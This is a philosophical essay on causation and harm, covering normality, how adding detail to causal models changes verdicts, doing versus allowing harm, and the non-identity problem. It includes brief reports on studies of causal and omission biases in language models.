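Language models learn from text in which people constantly single out particular causes, so they might pick up the same habits. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares models with people on a related skill, estimating how likely events are when two independent causes can produce the same effect. People tend to treat the causes as connected, and when one cause explains the effect, they don't lower their estimate of the other enough. Most of the models avoided the first error and lowered that estimate substantially, so in these tasks they followed the causal structure more closely than people do.

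This is only weak evidence that norms would influence the models less, because the tasks asked about probabilities, whereas norms affect people's judgments about which event was *the* cause. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) lists normality among the factors that influence human causal judgments, along with causal structure, intention, timing and whether someone acted or failed to act. The reversal that Icard and colleagues found would make a good test, because a model that had only learned to name the rule-breaker would give Billy a high rating whether the detector needed one person or two.

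### When the facts about what is normal change

If judgments of harm depend on what is common, they can change when a better model revises how common something is. Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to a routine antibiotic because she carries a certain gene variant. She would have been fine if she had not taken the drug or had not carried the variant. Doctors believe that 5% of people carry the variant. If we set the normality of the variant at 0.05 and of the prescription at 0.9, the formula of Icard and colleagues gives the variant a score of 0.995 as a cause and the prescription 0.145. Doctors then learn from a large study that 60% of people carry the variant. Its score falls slightly to 0.94, while the prescription's rises to 0.64.

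People who used to blame the patient's genes may now say that the drug harmed her, although the study found nothing new about what the drug did to her. The but-for test gives the same answer before and after the study, since she would have been fine without the drug either way. The new verdict is a correction only if the old one was partly a claim about what is unusual. The study may also lead to a rule that doctors must test for the variant before prescribing. A prescription that broke this rule would be abnormal in the moral sense as well, which would raise its score again.

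A harmful practice can be normal. Suppose every cotton mill in a district is full of dust, but only workers with sensitive lungs fall ill. If we rank situations by how common they are, a mill without dust is less normal than what actually happened, so a worker's sensitive lungs were a cause of his illness and the dust was not. Better statistics would confirm this ranking. If we rank situations by how mills ought to be run, the dust was a cause. The pen experiments suggest that people would follow the moral norm, but only if they think the dust is wrong, and they may not in a district where every mill is dusty. A default utility based on what workers expect has the same problem, because a worker who expects to fall ill is no worse off than his default when he does.

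People also confuse the two kinds of norm. Halpern and Hitchcock note that less than a century ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if it were wrong to do what most people don't. A teacher who believed this would presumably have blamed a child's trouble with writing on left-handedness rather than on the lessons. The teacher would have had to stop thinking it was wrong to be unusual, which learning exactly how many people are left-handed would not have achieved.

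## Does adding detail to a causal model change who caused the harm?

Verdicts about causes can change even when everyone agrees on what is normal, because the model behind them gains a variable. In the model of the cold flat, the equation L = V or F treats the agent's shut valve and the frost alike as ways for the tenant to lose her heat. Now suppose that shutting the valve also emptied the pipe, so the frost had nothing to burst. A new variable can represent this. Let B be 1 if the frost bursts the pipe and 0 if it doesn't. The equations become:

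- B = F and not V
- L = V or B

On the night in question, V and F are both 1, so B is 0.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which Beckers and colleagues use, lets us hold some other facts as they were while we change the act. In the small model, the only other fact to hold fixed is the frost. With the valve open and the frost still there, the tenant loses her heat, so shutting the valve was not a cause by itself. She keeps her heat only if we change both, so the valve and the frost are a joint cause. In the larger model, we can also hold B at 0, because the pipe did not burst. With the valve open and B still 0, the tenant keeps her heat (L = 0), so shutting the valve is a cause by itself and the frost is no longer needed as part of the cause.

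If the tenant's default is a warm flat, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the agent harmed her in the larger model but not in the small one.

### Detail that leaves the old relations alone

The larger model is consistent with the smaller one. If nobody intervenes on B, L is still 1 whenever V or F is 1, and 0 otherwise. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls such a model a conservative extension. It keeps all the old variables and adds new ones, and every old variable takes the same value as before, however we set the other old variables.

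Many improvements to a model are not conservative extensions. Suppose the modeller discovers a backup boiler that starts whenever the valve shuts. The old model predicted that the tenant would go cold when the valve shut, but she stays warm, so the modeller has to correct the old equation.

Halpern proves that a conservative extension preserves the truth of every statement about the old variables, including statements about what would happen if someone intervened on them. The tenant would have lost her heat with the valve open, and no conservative extension can change that. The but-for test therefore gives the same answer at every level of detail. So does the formula of Richens and colleagues. With an open valve as the default action and the frost certain, it gives a harm of 0 in both models. (If the frost is uncertain, a new variable such as a neighbour's thermometer reading can still supply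 evidence about it, which changes the estimate.)

New variables can also affect whether "the valve caused the loss" is true, even though the claim seems to mention only old ones. The valve counts as a cause if there is a suitable set of facts that we could hold fixed, and each new variable adds more sets to try.

A model can also describe the outcome in more detail. Suppose the agent shut the valve at nine in the evening and the frost would have burst the pipe at three in the morning. If the model records the heat hour by hour, then by the but-for test the agent caused the tenant to lose six hours of warmth. The old answer about L was correct, but L recorded only whether she lost her heat that night, and she may also care how long she was cold.

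### Two stories behind one equation

Suppose instead that the frost burst the pipe at eight and the agent shut the valve at nine, when the flat was already getting no heat. Let C be 1 if the valve cuts off heat that would otherwise have arrived. Then C = V and not F, and L = F or C. This is also a conservative extension of the small model, but in it the frost is the sole cause. The equation L = V or F fits both stories, and which one is true depends on the order of events. Someone who had blamed both the valve and the frost would have to change their mind on learning the order, so this is a correction in the same sense as the verdict on bleeding patients.

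Halpern makes the same point about five examples that critics had used against the Halpern–Pearl definition. In one, five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first person, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes. In a model that contains only the votes and the result, the three votes to stay are causes of going. If variables for which rule applied are added, those votes are no longer causes. But Halpern describes a different pair of rules that gives the same result for every possible set of votes, and under those rules the votes to stay are causes again.

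Adding variables can make up for a faulty definition of causation. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The original Halpern–Pearl definition of 2001 counts A's loading as a cause of death, and Halpern and Pearl changed it in 2005 partly to avoid this. Halpern shows that the old definition also gives the right answer if we add a variable for whether B fires a loaded gun. He proves that such a fix always exists when the two definitions disagree about a single event, although the added variables may be artificial.

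Replacing variables is riskier than adding them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Ned Hall, Alice finds out how Betty will vote and David finds out how Edward will vote, and each result goes into a record. David's finding has nothing to do with Betty's record. If we replace Alice's finding with a variable for whether the two findings agree, we lose no information, since we can work out Alice's finding from David's and the new variable. But David's finding now counts as a cause of Betty's record. Hall calls this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that it would be right in another story, where someone learns only that Betty and Edward agree and a clerk infers Betty's vote from David's report. This is a good defence of the definition, but a system that learns its own variables from data might not be able to determine which story applies. *The metaphysics of causal models* notes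 that even advocates of these methods admit there is no complete procedure for choosing the correct model of a situation.

### Verdicts that alternate without end

Halpern then proves that a verdict could keep changing as a model gains detail. His proof uses the 2005 definition of causation, which lets us suppose that other facts had been different when we test whether A caused B. The definition also requires that, with A in place, B still occurs even if we undo some of those changes or put other variables back to their actual values.

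Let A be the bodyguard's antidote and B the survival of the person who drank the unpoisoned coffee. Halpern's sequence begins as follows, with every variable equal to 1 in the actual situation:

| Variables in the model | When B would be 0 | Did A cause B? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Never | No |
| Add X | A = 0 and X = 0 | Yes |
| Add Y, which copies X | A, X and Y are all 0, or A = 1 and X differs from Y | No |
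| Add X′ | As above, or A = 0 and X′ = 0 | Yes |

X could represent whether an assassin holds back, with X = 0 meaning there is poison in the cup. If we suppose X = 0, the drinker survives with the antidote and dies without it, so the antidote becomes a cause of the drinker's survival.

Once we add the next variable, Y, the antidote is no longer a cause. If we suppose X = 0, then Y is 0 as well, and survival again depends on the antidote. But the safeguard lets us return Y to its actual value of 1 while the antidote is in the cup. X and Y then differ, and the drinker dies. Supposing Y = 0 directly doesn't help, because returning X to 1 would also make them differ. Adding X′ makes the antidote a cause again in the same way that X did, adding a copy of X′ reverses that, and the sequence can continue forever.

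Each model is a conservative extension of the one before. The same construction works for any two unrelated events that both happen. Halpern finds the result "somewhat disconcerting", but he doesn't think it is a problem in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. He argues that few such discoveries remain, because we would probably have noticed sooner if a variable mattered in ordinary circumstances.

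### If new variables behave as expected

Halpern makes this argument precise with a normality ordering. He assumes that a situation in which a new variable departs from its equation is never as normal as the actual one. The situation that made the antidote a cause, in which the cup is poisoned even though the assassin held back, departs from the equation in this way, so it no longer counts.

Under this assumption, a conservative extension can stop a single event from being a cause, as happens to Billy's throw when a model adds the fact that Suzy's rock hit the bottle first. It can't turn a single event that isn't a cause into one, so an event that loses that status can't regain it through further conservative extensions.

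The answer is less stable for combinations of events. Halpern imagines a vote that two scanners read and a third device that registers 1 if both scanners do. The candidate wins if the vote, the first scanner or the third device registers 1. In this model the first scanner's reading is a cause of the win by itself, so the two readings together are not a cause, because the second is superfluous. Adding one variable to the model makes the two readings together a cause and neither a cause alone. Adding another makes the combination not a cause again. So added detail can change whether a combination is a cause from no to yes and back to no, but Halpern proves that it can never change the answer from yes to no and back to yes.

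He concedes that the assumption is strong. Under the 2005 definition, we show that Suzy's throw was a cause by considering a case in which neither child threw. That case also departs from what happened, but a day without rock-throwing isn't abnormal. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that, as far as the new variables are concerned, what actually happened was normal. This is reasonable when the added detail is an assassin who never existed, but less so in an accident investigation, where the overlooked detail is often the unusual one.

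### What holds for the modified definition

Halpern introduced the modified definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The BSPS's review of his later book *Actual Causality* reports that he presents it as the best of his three versions. Because the modified definition only lets us hold other facts as they actually were, the verdicts that remain stable when we add detail to a model differ from those under the other versions.

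Once a single event is a cause on the modified definition, it remains one in every conservative extension. It is a cause because the outcome depends on it when some of the original variables are held at their actual values. This is a statement about the original variables alone, and Halpern showed that conservative extensions preserve all such statements. The verdict on a single event can therefore change at most once, from not a cause to a cause, as it did for the valve.

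Whether A is part of a joint cause can still alternate, as the antidote sequence also shows. After X enters the model, A and X jointly cause B. After Y enters, X is a cause by itself, because B would fail if X changed while Y stayed at 1, so A is superfluous and no longer part of the cause. When X′ enters, A and X′ form a new joint cause.

Under the one-way rule, adding detail can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse, and some of the new "yes" answers are not improvements. Suppose a neighbour was whistling on the night the tenant lost her heat. We add a variable N that is 1 if he whistled and 0 if he didn't, and stipulate that she would have kept her heat if N had been 1 without any whistling. N always matches the whistling, so the original model's relations still hold. But if we hold N at 1 and remove the whistling, she keeps her heat. In the new model, the whistling is therefore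 a cause of her cold flat, and adding more detail can't change that.

Halpern's assumption about normality would rule this out, since N departs from its equation. But it would also rule out the verdict on the valve, which depends on a situation where a hard frost fails to burst a full pipe. The valve and the frost would then stay joint causes however much anyone learned about pipes, so in this case the assumption keeps the answer stable by preventing a correction.

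A better way to separate B from N is to ask whether their equations are true. Halpern says that adding a variable commits a modeller to being able to intervene on it, and Halpern and Hitchcock point out that people can, in principle, check the results of interventions. On a frosty night with the valve open, an engineer could set B to 0 by wrapping the pipe in heating cable, and the tenant would stay warm. No known mechanism would make the flat warm when N and the whistling differed.

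Even true equations can lead to a bad verdict. In the sharpshooter case that Richens and colleagues use against the definition, the soldier dies whether or not his officer swims out to him, so the officer isn't a cause in a model with only his choice and the soldier's death. Adding the two sharpshooters makes him a cause, because we can then hold fixed the fact that one of them never fired. The sharpshooters are real, and anyone could check what would happen if somebody disarmed them. Most people would still prefer the simpler model's verdict, and on the modified definition no conservative extension will restore it.

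### Coarser models

People and machines usually work with models that leave out most of the detail, so it matters what a coarse model gets right. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a test for this that uses a map from each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is faithful if both methods always give the same result.

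The valve model without B passes this test, using a map that drops B. If we open the valve on a frosty night, the pipe bursts in the detailed model, and the tenant loses her heat in both models. Yet the two models give different verdicts on whether shutting the valve was a cause by itself. Faithful coarse-graining preserves the effects of interventions, and therefore but-for verdicts, but not verdicts about actual causes.

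Merging variables can leave even but-for questions without an answer. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL. On the traditional view, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet that raises a patient's total by 20 points through LDL would then make heart disease more likely, while one that raises it by 20 points through HDL would make it less likely. A model that contains only the total has no correct equation for how raising it affects heart disease, so "Did the rise in his cholesterol harm him?" has no answer until someone splits the total into LDL and HDL.

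Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern made the test stricter in 2019. Rubenstein and colleagues compare probabilities, and Beckers and Halpern pointed out that some choices of probabilities can hide a mismatch between the models. For example, if every diet in a population happened to raise LDL and HDL in the same proportion, total cholesterol would seem to have one definite effect. Beckers and Halpern require the two models to agree in each situation separately, and their strictest version covers every intervention that the coarse model can describe.

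Few useful models are exactly faithful, and Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern later extended the account to models that are only approximately so. If a coarse model predicts the welfare from each act to within some margin, the size of the harm under Richens and colleagues' formula is wrong by at most twice that margin. But even a small error can change a yes-or-no verdict about whether there was harm. If the tenant's default is a flat at 18 degrees, an error of half a degree can decide whether a flat at 17.8 degrees counts as a harm.

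Engineers can use coarse models to search for causes. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) covers systems that involve chance, where a cause must make its effect more probable while other relevant facts stay the same. In one example, a simulated car has to climb out of a valley to reach a flag. The probability that it passes through a state with a certain position, speed and acceleration and then fails to reach the flag is 0.345. The probability that it fails without passing through that state is 0.15, so the state is a cause of failure.

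Checking every candidate in a large system takes too long, so their algorithm groups similar states together and searches the coarse model. Any cause it finds there, they report, is also a cause in the detailed model. If it finds none, the detailed model may still contain one, so the algorithm divides the groups more finely and searches again. Both points also hold for single events on the modified definition. Searching this way was up to 95% more efficient in tests that included a simulated F-16 autopilot.

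### What the agent should do on a frosty night

For the tenant, the effects of detail look like this. "More detail" means any further conservative extension, without an assumption about normality:

| Question | Without B | With B | Could more detail change the answer with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she have kept her heat with the valve open? | No | No | No |
| How much harm did the agent do, on the formula of Richens and colleagues? | 0 | 0 | No |
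| Did the agent harm her, on the definition of Beckers and colleagues? | No | Yes | No |
| Was the frost part of a cause? | Yes | No | Yes |

The answers in the top two rows stay the same when detail is added to the model, because they depend only on what would have happened under the alternative act. The answers in the other two rows depend on how the loss came about, which a coarse model may leave out.

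The difference affects what an agent would do. Suppose a hard frost is certain and minutes away. The tenant will lose her heat whether or not the agent shuts the valve, but the pipe will burst if the valve stays open. An agent that avoids harm as Beckers and colleagues define it, and looks only at the tenant's warmth, is free to shut the valve while its model lacks B. Once it learns how pipes burst, it counts shutting the valve as a harm and leaving it open as harmless, so it lets the pipe burst. An agent that uses the formula of Richens and colleagues, with an open valve as its default, counts no harm either way, so it can save the pipe whether or not its model includes B.

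## Does the line between doing harm and allowing it survive full causal knowledge?

The heating agent can also leave the tenant cold by doing nothing. Suppose a caretaker shut the tenant's valve by mistake, and the agent notices but doesn't reopen it. Many people would judge the agent less harshly than if it had shut the valve itself, although the tenant ends up just as cold. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, if everything else is equal.

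The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases Philippa Foot used to illustrate the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A judge can frame and kill an innocent man, or allow rioters to kill five other people. The driver of a runaway trolley can run over five people, or turn it so that it runs over one. Foot thought it wrong for the judge to kill the man, but not wrong for the driver to turn. The judge is choosing between killing one person and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill someone either way.

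Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver in the trolley problem with a bystander, who must choose between killing one person and letting five die. Most people still think the bystander may turn the trolley. Frances Kamm replies that the distinction between killing and letting die can matter even if they are right. If there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone, which is hard to explain if killing is no worse than letting die.

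James Rachels argued that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks they behaved equally badly. Shelly Kagan also denies that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it, but he doesn't accept this argument, because a factor can matter in some cases without making a difference in every pair of cases.

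### What the equations leave out

On a mild night, the tenant loses her heat if and only if her valve is shut, no matter who shut it. A model with the equation L = V therefore covers both stories, and in both she would have kept her heat if the agent had behaved differently.

The two cases differ in a more detailed model. Let P be 1 if the valve was shut before the agent made its choice, and let M be 1 if the agent moves the valve. The valve ends up shut if exactly one of P and M is 1. When the agent shuts the valve, P is 0 and M is 1. When it leaves the valve shut after the caretaker's mistake, P is 1 and M is 0. But the model gives neither value of M a special status, and the loss depends on M in both cases. Someone still has to say which of these facts separates doing from allowing, and why it should matter.

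The formula of Richens and colleagues distinguishes doing harm from allowing it only if a designer makes doing nothing the default action, because the formula never counts taking the default as a harm.

### Would it have happened without the agent?

One proposal is that a person does harm if the harm would not have happened in their absence, and allows it if it would have happened anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. This is another case of preemption. The proposal implies that Franz merely allowed the death, so an investigator who accepted the proposal would have to reclassify his act from doing harm to allowing it after learning about Hans.

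Kagan considers a test that asks what would have happened if the agent had reacted differently, but this test erases the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If a man watches a woman drown, she would have lived had he saved her, so he would count as doing harm.

### Most of the things the agent could have done

Jonathan Bennett proposed a test for distinguishing doing from allowing that needs only facts about the agent's options. Someone's conduct is positively relevant to an outcome, which roughly means that they did it, if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it. If most of them would have, the conduct is negatively relevant. Salting a slug is positively relevant to its death, because nearly anything else the person could have done would have spared it. Failing to move a slug out of the path of a car is negatively relevant, because the slug would also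 have died if the person had done almost anything other than move it.

Warren Quinn objected to Bennett's test with a case involving two people, Henry and Bill. If Henry stays completely still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so the test counts staying still as killing, though most people would say that Henry lets Bill die. Bennett answered that people can kill by keeping still, as when someone sitting on another person's chest stays there until that person suffocates.

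Howard-Snyder's objection is harder to answer. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so by Bennett's test Sassan did not do the harm, although he fired the bullet that killed Victor.

A full causal model would give precise answers to Bennett's question once someone decided how to count ways of behaving. But discovering Baxter would make its answer about Sassan wrong. Bennett also concluded that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight in itself. He thought killing seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid.

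### A physical connection

Physics might offer a way to draw the line. A thrown rock carries momentum from the thrower to the window it breaks, but nothing passes from a person to a plant they fail to water. Phil Dowe and Wesley Salmon hold that causes are connected to their effects by processes like the rock's flight, in which an object carries a conserved quantity such as momentum. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe calls omissions and preventions "quasi-causation". On his view, the heat caused the flowers' death, and the neighbour who neglected them only quasi-caused it, because watering them would have prevented it.

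Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that many guns work by removing a barrier. The trigger moves a catch, and a spring that was already compressed drives the firing mechanism, so the energy that fires the bullet doesn't come from the shooter's finger. *Causation by Disconnection* (Schaffer 2000) argues that this is causation with no physical connection between cause and effect. Dowe accepts a similar result about drowning. On his view, holding someone's head under water is, strictly speaking, only quasi-causation, because it kills her by keeping oxygen from her.

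Dowe thinks the difference between causation and quasi-causation matters in metaphysics and that people can ignore it in practice, since quasi-causation arguably tracks moral responsibility in the same way causation does. That is reasonable, but it means his line can't be the one in the doctrine of doing and allowing. A detective who learns how triggers work won't conclude that gunmen merely allow their victims to die. More physical knowledge would sharpen Dowe's line, and would also show that more and more ordinary killings are cases of quasi-causation.

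*Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) suggests instead that events can be causally connected in many ways and that there is no single causal relation for philosophers to find.

### Starting a sequence, or removing a barrier

On Foot's own account, people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove something that would have stopped it, which Foot calls enabling. The distinction doesn't depend on bodily movement, since an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and doesn't just allow it to be spoiled.

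The account fits a doctor who takes one patient off a ventilator because five others need it. The patient's illness was already killing him, and the doctor removed the barrier to it. Most people would say she let him die. But suppose a man jumps from a burning building, and his enemy pulls away the net a firefighter has put beneath him. The enemy also removed a barrier, yet he seems to have killed the man.

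Samuel Rickless thinks the enemy also only allowed the death, and that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. He treats a hangman differently because, although a trapdoor is a barrier to falling, the man standing on it is under no threat until someone pulls the lever, so the hangman starts the sequence. The same reply would presumably work for Schaffer's gun, but it depends on when a threat counts as already under way. Gravity pulls on the man on the trapdoor as it does on the man in the air, and measuring the forces more accurately wouldn't show why only one of them was already in danger.

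Jeff McMahan argues that removing protection counts as allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and the protection either needs continuing support or isn't working yet. This distinguishes the doctor from the enemy, but it makes the classification depend on who supplied the protection, which doesn't affect how the patient or the jumper dies.

*Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* reports that many ethicists and most legal systems class withdrawing treatment as an omission, like never starting it. *On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* sets out the opposing argument that switching off a ventilator is the decisive cause of death, whereas a doctor who never starts one doesn't cause the death. The disagreement doesn't come from missing information about ventilators.

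### Rights and ownership

Under Quinn's causal test, someone does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows it if that contribution is a failure to act. Quinn argues that the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be helped, because if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community rather than to him.

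Howard-Snyder replied that this shows only that some rights must take priority. Someone could just as well divide rights into those concerning the upper half of the body and those concerning the lower half.

Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap with an account based on belonging. She holds that people do harm if an unbroken chain of suitable facts leads from their behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to someone else. An absence, such as a rope that nobody threw, is normally only a background condition. But the absence of a barrier counts as a link in the chain if the barrier belonged to the victim. So if a man falls, a woman who took away his own safety net did him harm, while a woman who didn't lend him hers allowed it. Woollard argues that our bodies and possessions are really ours only if others may not intrude on them and we don't always have to use them to help others. The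 book review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm, partly because it relies on what people normally presuppose.

A fuller causal model would help to apply Quinn's and Woollard's accounts of doing and allowing harm, by showing whether a causal chain runs from the agent to the victim. But it wouldn't show who owns a safety net that the agent removes. If the line between doing and allowing depends on ownership, a new contract could move it without any physical change.

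The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's view that reasons based on the victim's moral status arguably apply equally to human and machine agents. Reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to machines without experiences.

Kagan and Bennett argue that no account can both match the way people ordinarily draw the line and explain why it matters morally. Bennett's test, for example, is clear but has no moral weight. Woollard's account is a serious answer, but it relies heavily on ownership. Someone who doubts that owning a net is so important will also doubt the line, and more causal facts wouldn't settle the question.

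### How people draw the line

People's moral judgments affect whether they see someone as doing harm or allowing it. In one story from *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008), an emergency doctor disconnects a patient from a machine. Some readers were told he thinks that the poor man deserves to die with dignity, and others that he thinks "the bum deserves to die" and that resources should go to other people. The second group was more likely to say that the doctor "ended" the patient's life rather than "allowed it to end". David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020. People tended to say that a doctor allowed a patient's life to end if the patient wanted to die, and ended it if the patient didn't, whether the doctor withheld treatment or gave a lethal injection.

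Causal judgments also influence moral ones. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harmful actions differently from harmful omissions mainly because they see them as different kinds of causal contribution. But how people classify an act doesn't always determine whether they think it wrong. *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues) found that the agents' intentions affected whether people thought an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing.

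The weight people give to the distinction between doing and allowing harm also depends on whether they judge the choices separately or together. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, asked people about policies that knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage, or that allow the greater damage to happen. When participants judged a decision to do damage on its own, their approval depended partly on how strongly they endorsed moral rules. When they saw both choices side by side, their approval depended on the total harm and not on whether the harm was done or allowed.

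### Language models

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, which set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 participants, described in their preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found the same effect. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question changed which choice "no" stood for. People showed no such tendency.

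Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of dilemmas for *OMIT the Action* in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer painlessly only if asked, and in the second, he will kill it unless told to stop. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have him do it?" and "Will you stop him?" lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. The researchers count this as omission bias.

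Eight models did this in 30% of pairs on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. These figures are high partly because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated adherents of five moral theories disagreed. In a random sample from the full set of 657, the average was 17%. Among five further models, the rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GLM-4.6. In all three families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate, as with Llama 3.1, where the rate fell from 49% to 11%. This might suggest that more capable models give the line less weight, but the researchers warn that differences in training may also contribute.

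The test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because inaction is always the "no" answer. GPT-4o, the exception in the preprint, had the lowest rate of the thirteen models, at 6.0%. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to moral questions can change when a prompt labels the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

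Answering "no" twice may also not be a mistake. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing could, without contradiction, refuse both to have the deer killed and to stop a friend who is about to kill it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't show whether action or inaction is morally better.

Prompts that asked for reasoning had mixed effects. Asking the eight models to think step by step lowered the average rate of double inaction from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of intervening in both versions from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the same situation with the default reversed, which should have exposed any inconsistency, raised double inaction to 57%.

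## Can an act harm someone who would not exist without it?

In the cases so far, the possible victim would have existed whatever the agent did. In "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that this is often untrue of future people. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later than they did, that child would have grown from a different egg and sperm and would not have been you. Parfit claims only that you would not in fact have existed. He doesn't claim that you could not possibly have come about in another way, which philosophers dispute.

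Parfit's main example is a community that must choose whether to deplete certain resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the choice also affects whom people marry and when they have children, and these effects spread. He thinks that after a century or two, nobody alive in the community would have been born under the other policy. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if railways and cars had never been invented. If people in the depleted world have lives worth living, depletion isn't worse for them, because under conservation they would never have existed. So depletion seems to harm nobody.

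### Two policies, two children

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Under policy A, a couple has a girl, Mia, whose lifetime welfare is 40. Policy B changes the couple's plans slightly, so they conceive at a different time and have a boy, Leo, whose lifetime welfare is 60. Any life with welfare above zero is worth living, and the policies affect nobody else. The government chooses A.

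The counterfactual account compares Mia's 40 with what she would have had under B, but she would not exist under B. Some philosophers conclude that the comparison makes no sense, so A neither harmed nor benefited her. Others count never existing as zero, so on their view A benefited her by 40. On both views, A did not harm her, and Leo does not exist to be harmed. If Mia herself would have had 60 under B, A would have harmed her by 20.

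Parfit devised a pair of medical programmes to test whether this difference matters. One treats pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year are born without a disability they would otherwise have had. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. There is money for only one. Cancelling the first is worse for the children who could have been treated, while cancelling the second is worse for nobody. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, and reports that more of the people he knows agree than disagree. His poll is informal, but if he is right, people care about something that the counterfactual account of harm leaves out.

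### Accepting that nobody is harmed

David Boonin accepts that choices like A harm nobody and are not wrong. *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* (Johansson 2018) sets out Boonin's argument that such an act harms nobody because it makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. According to the argument, an act that harms nobody wrongs nobody, and an act that wrongs nobody is permissible.

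Boonin argues that people resist this conclusion because, in ordinary life, an act that leaves someone badly off has usually made them worse off, and people find it hard to keep in mind that these cases are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* objects that philosophers have had the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still think depletion is wrong. The reasoning behind the conclusion also implies that slavery did not harm the descendants of enslaved people, because without slavery different people would have been born. Many theorists reject that implication, though nobody denies that slavery harmed the people who were enslaved.

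### Wronged but not worse off

In an example by Gregory Kavka, a couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. One response is that the couple violated the child's right not to be a slave, whether or not they made the child worse off. James Woodward supports this with an example in which a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him.

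Parfit replies with the story of a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. If his mother violated his right to a good start in life, Parfit argues, he could waive that right, and the objection to what she did would disappear. The philosopher David Velleman answers that being glad to be alive doesn't waive the right. A second difficulty is that an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would violate the same right by having a child, though few people would say they acted wrongly.

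Rights also don't cover milder cases. In one version of Parfit's depletion case, the people who live after the resources have run down are still much better off than we are, and it is hard to see which of their rights we violated. Similarly, if a lifetime welfare of 40 means a comfortable life, Mia has no obvious right to more.

On the non-comparative accounts of Harman and Shiffrin, a policy that causes Mia to have a painful disease harms her even if she could not have existed without it. Johansson develops a point by Bradley against this view. Suppose Mia's condition causes her no pain and only limits how much she can enjoy life. Choosing the policy still seems wrong if the alternative was to have a different child without the condition. But if the only alternative had been to have no child at all, having Mia would have been fine. The act affects Mia in the same way in both cases, so its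 effect on her can't be the main reason it is wrong in the first.

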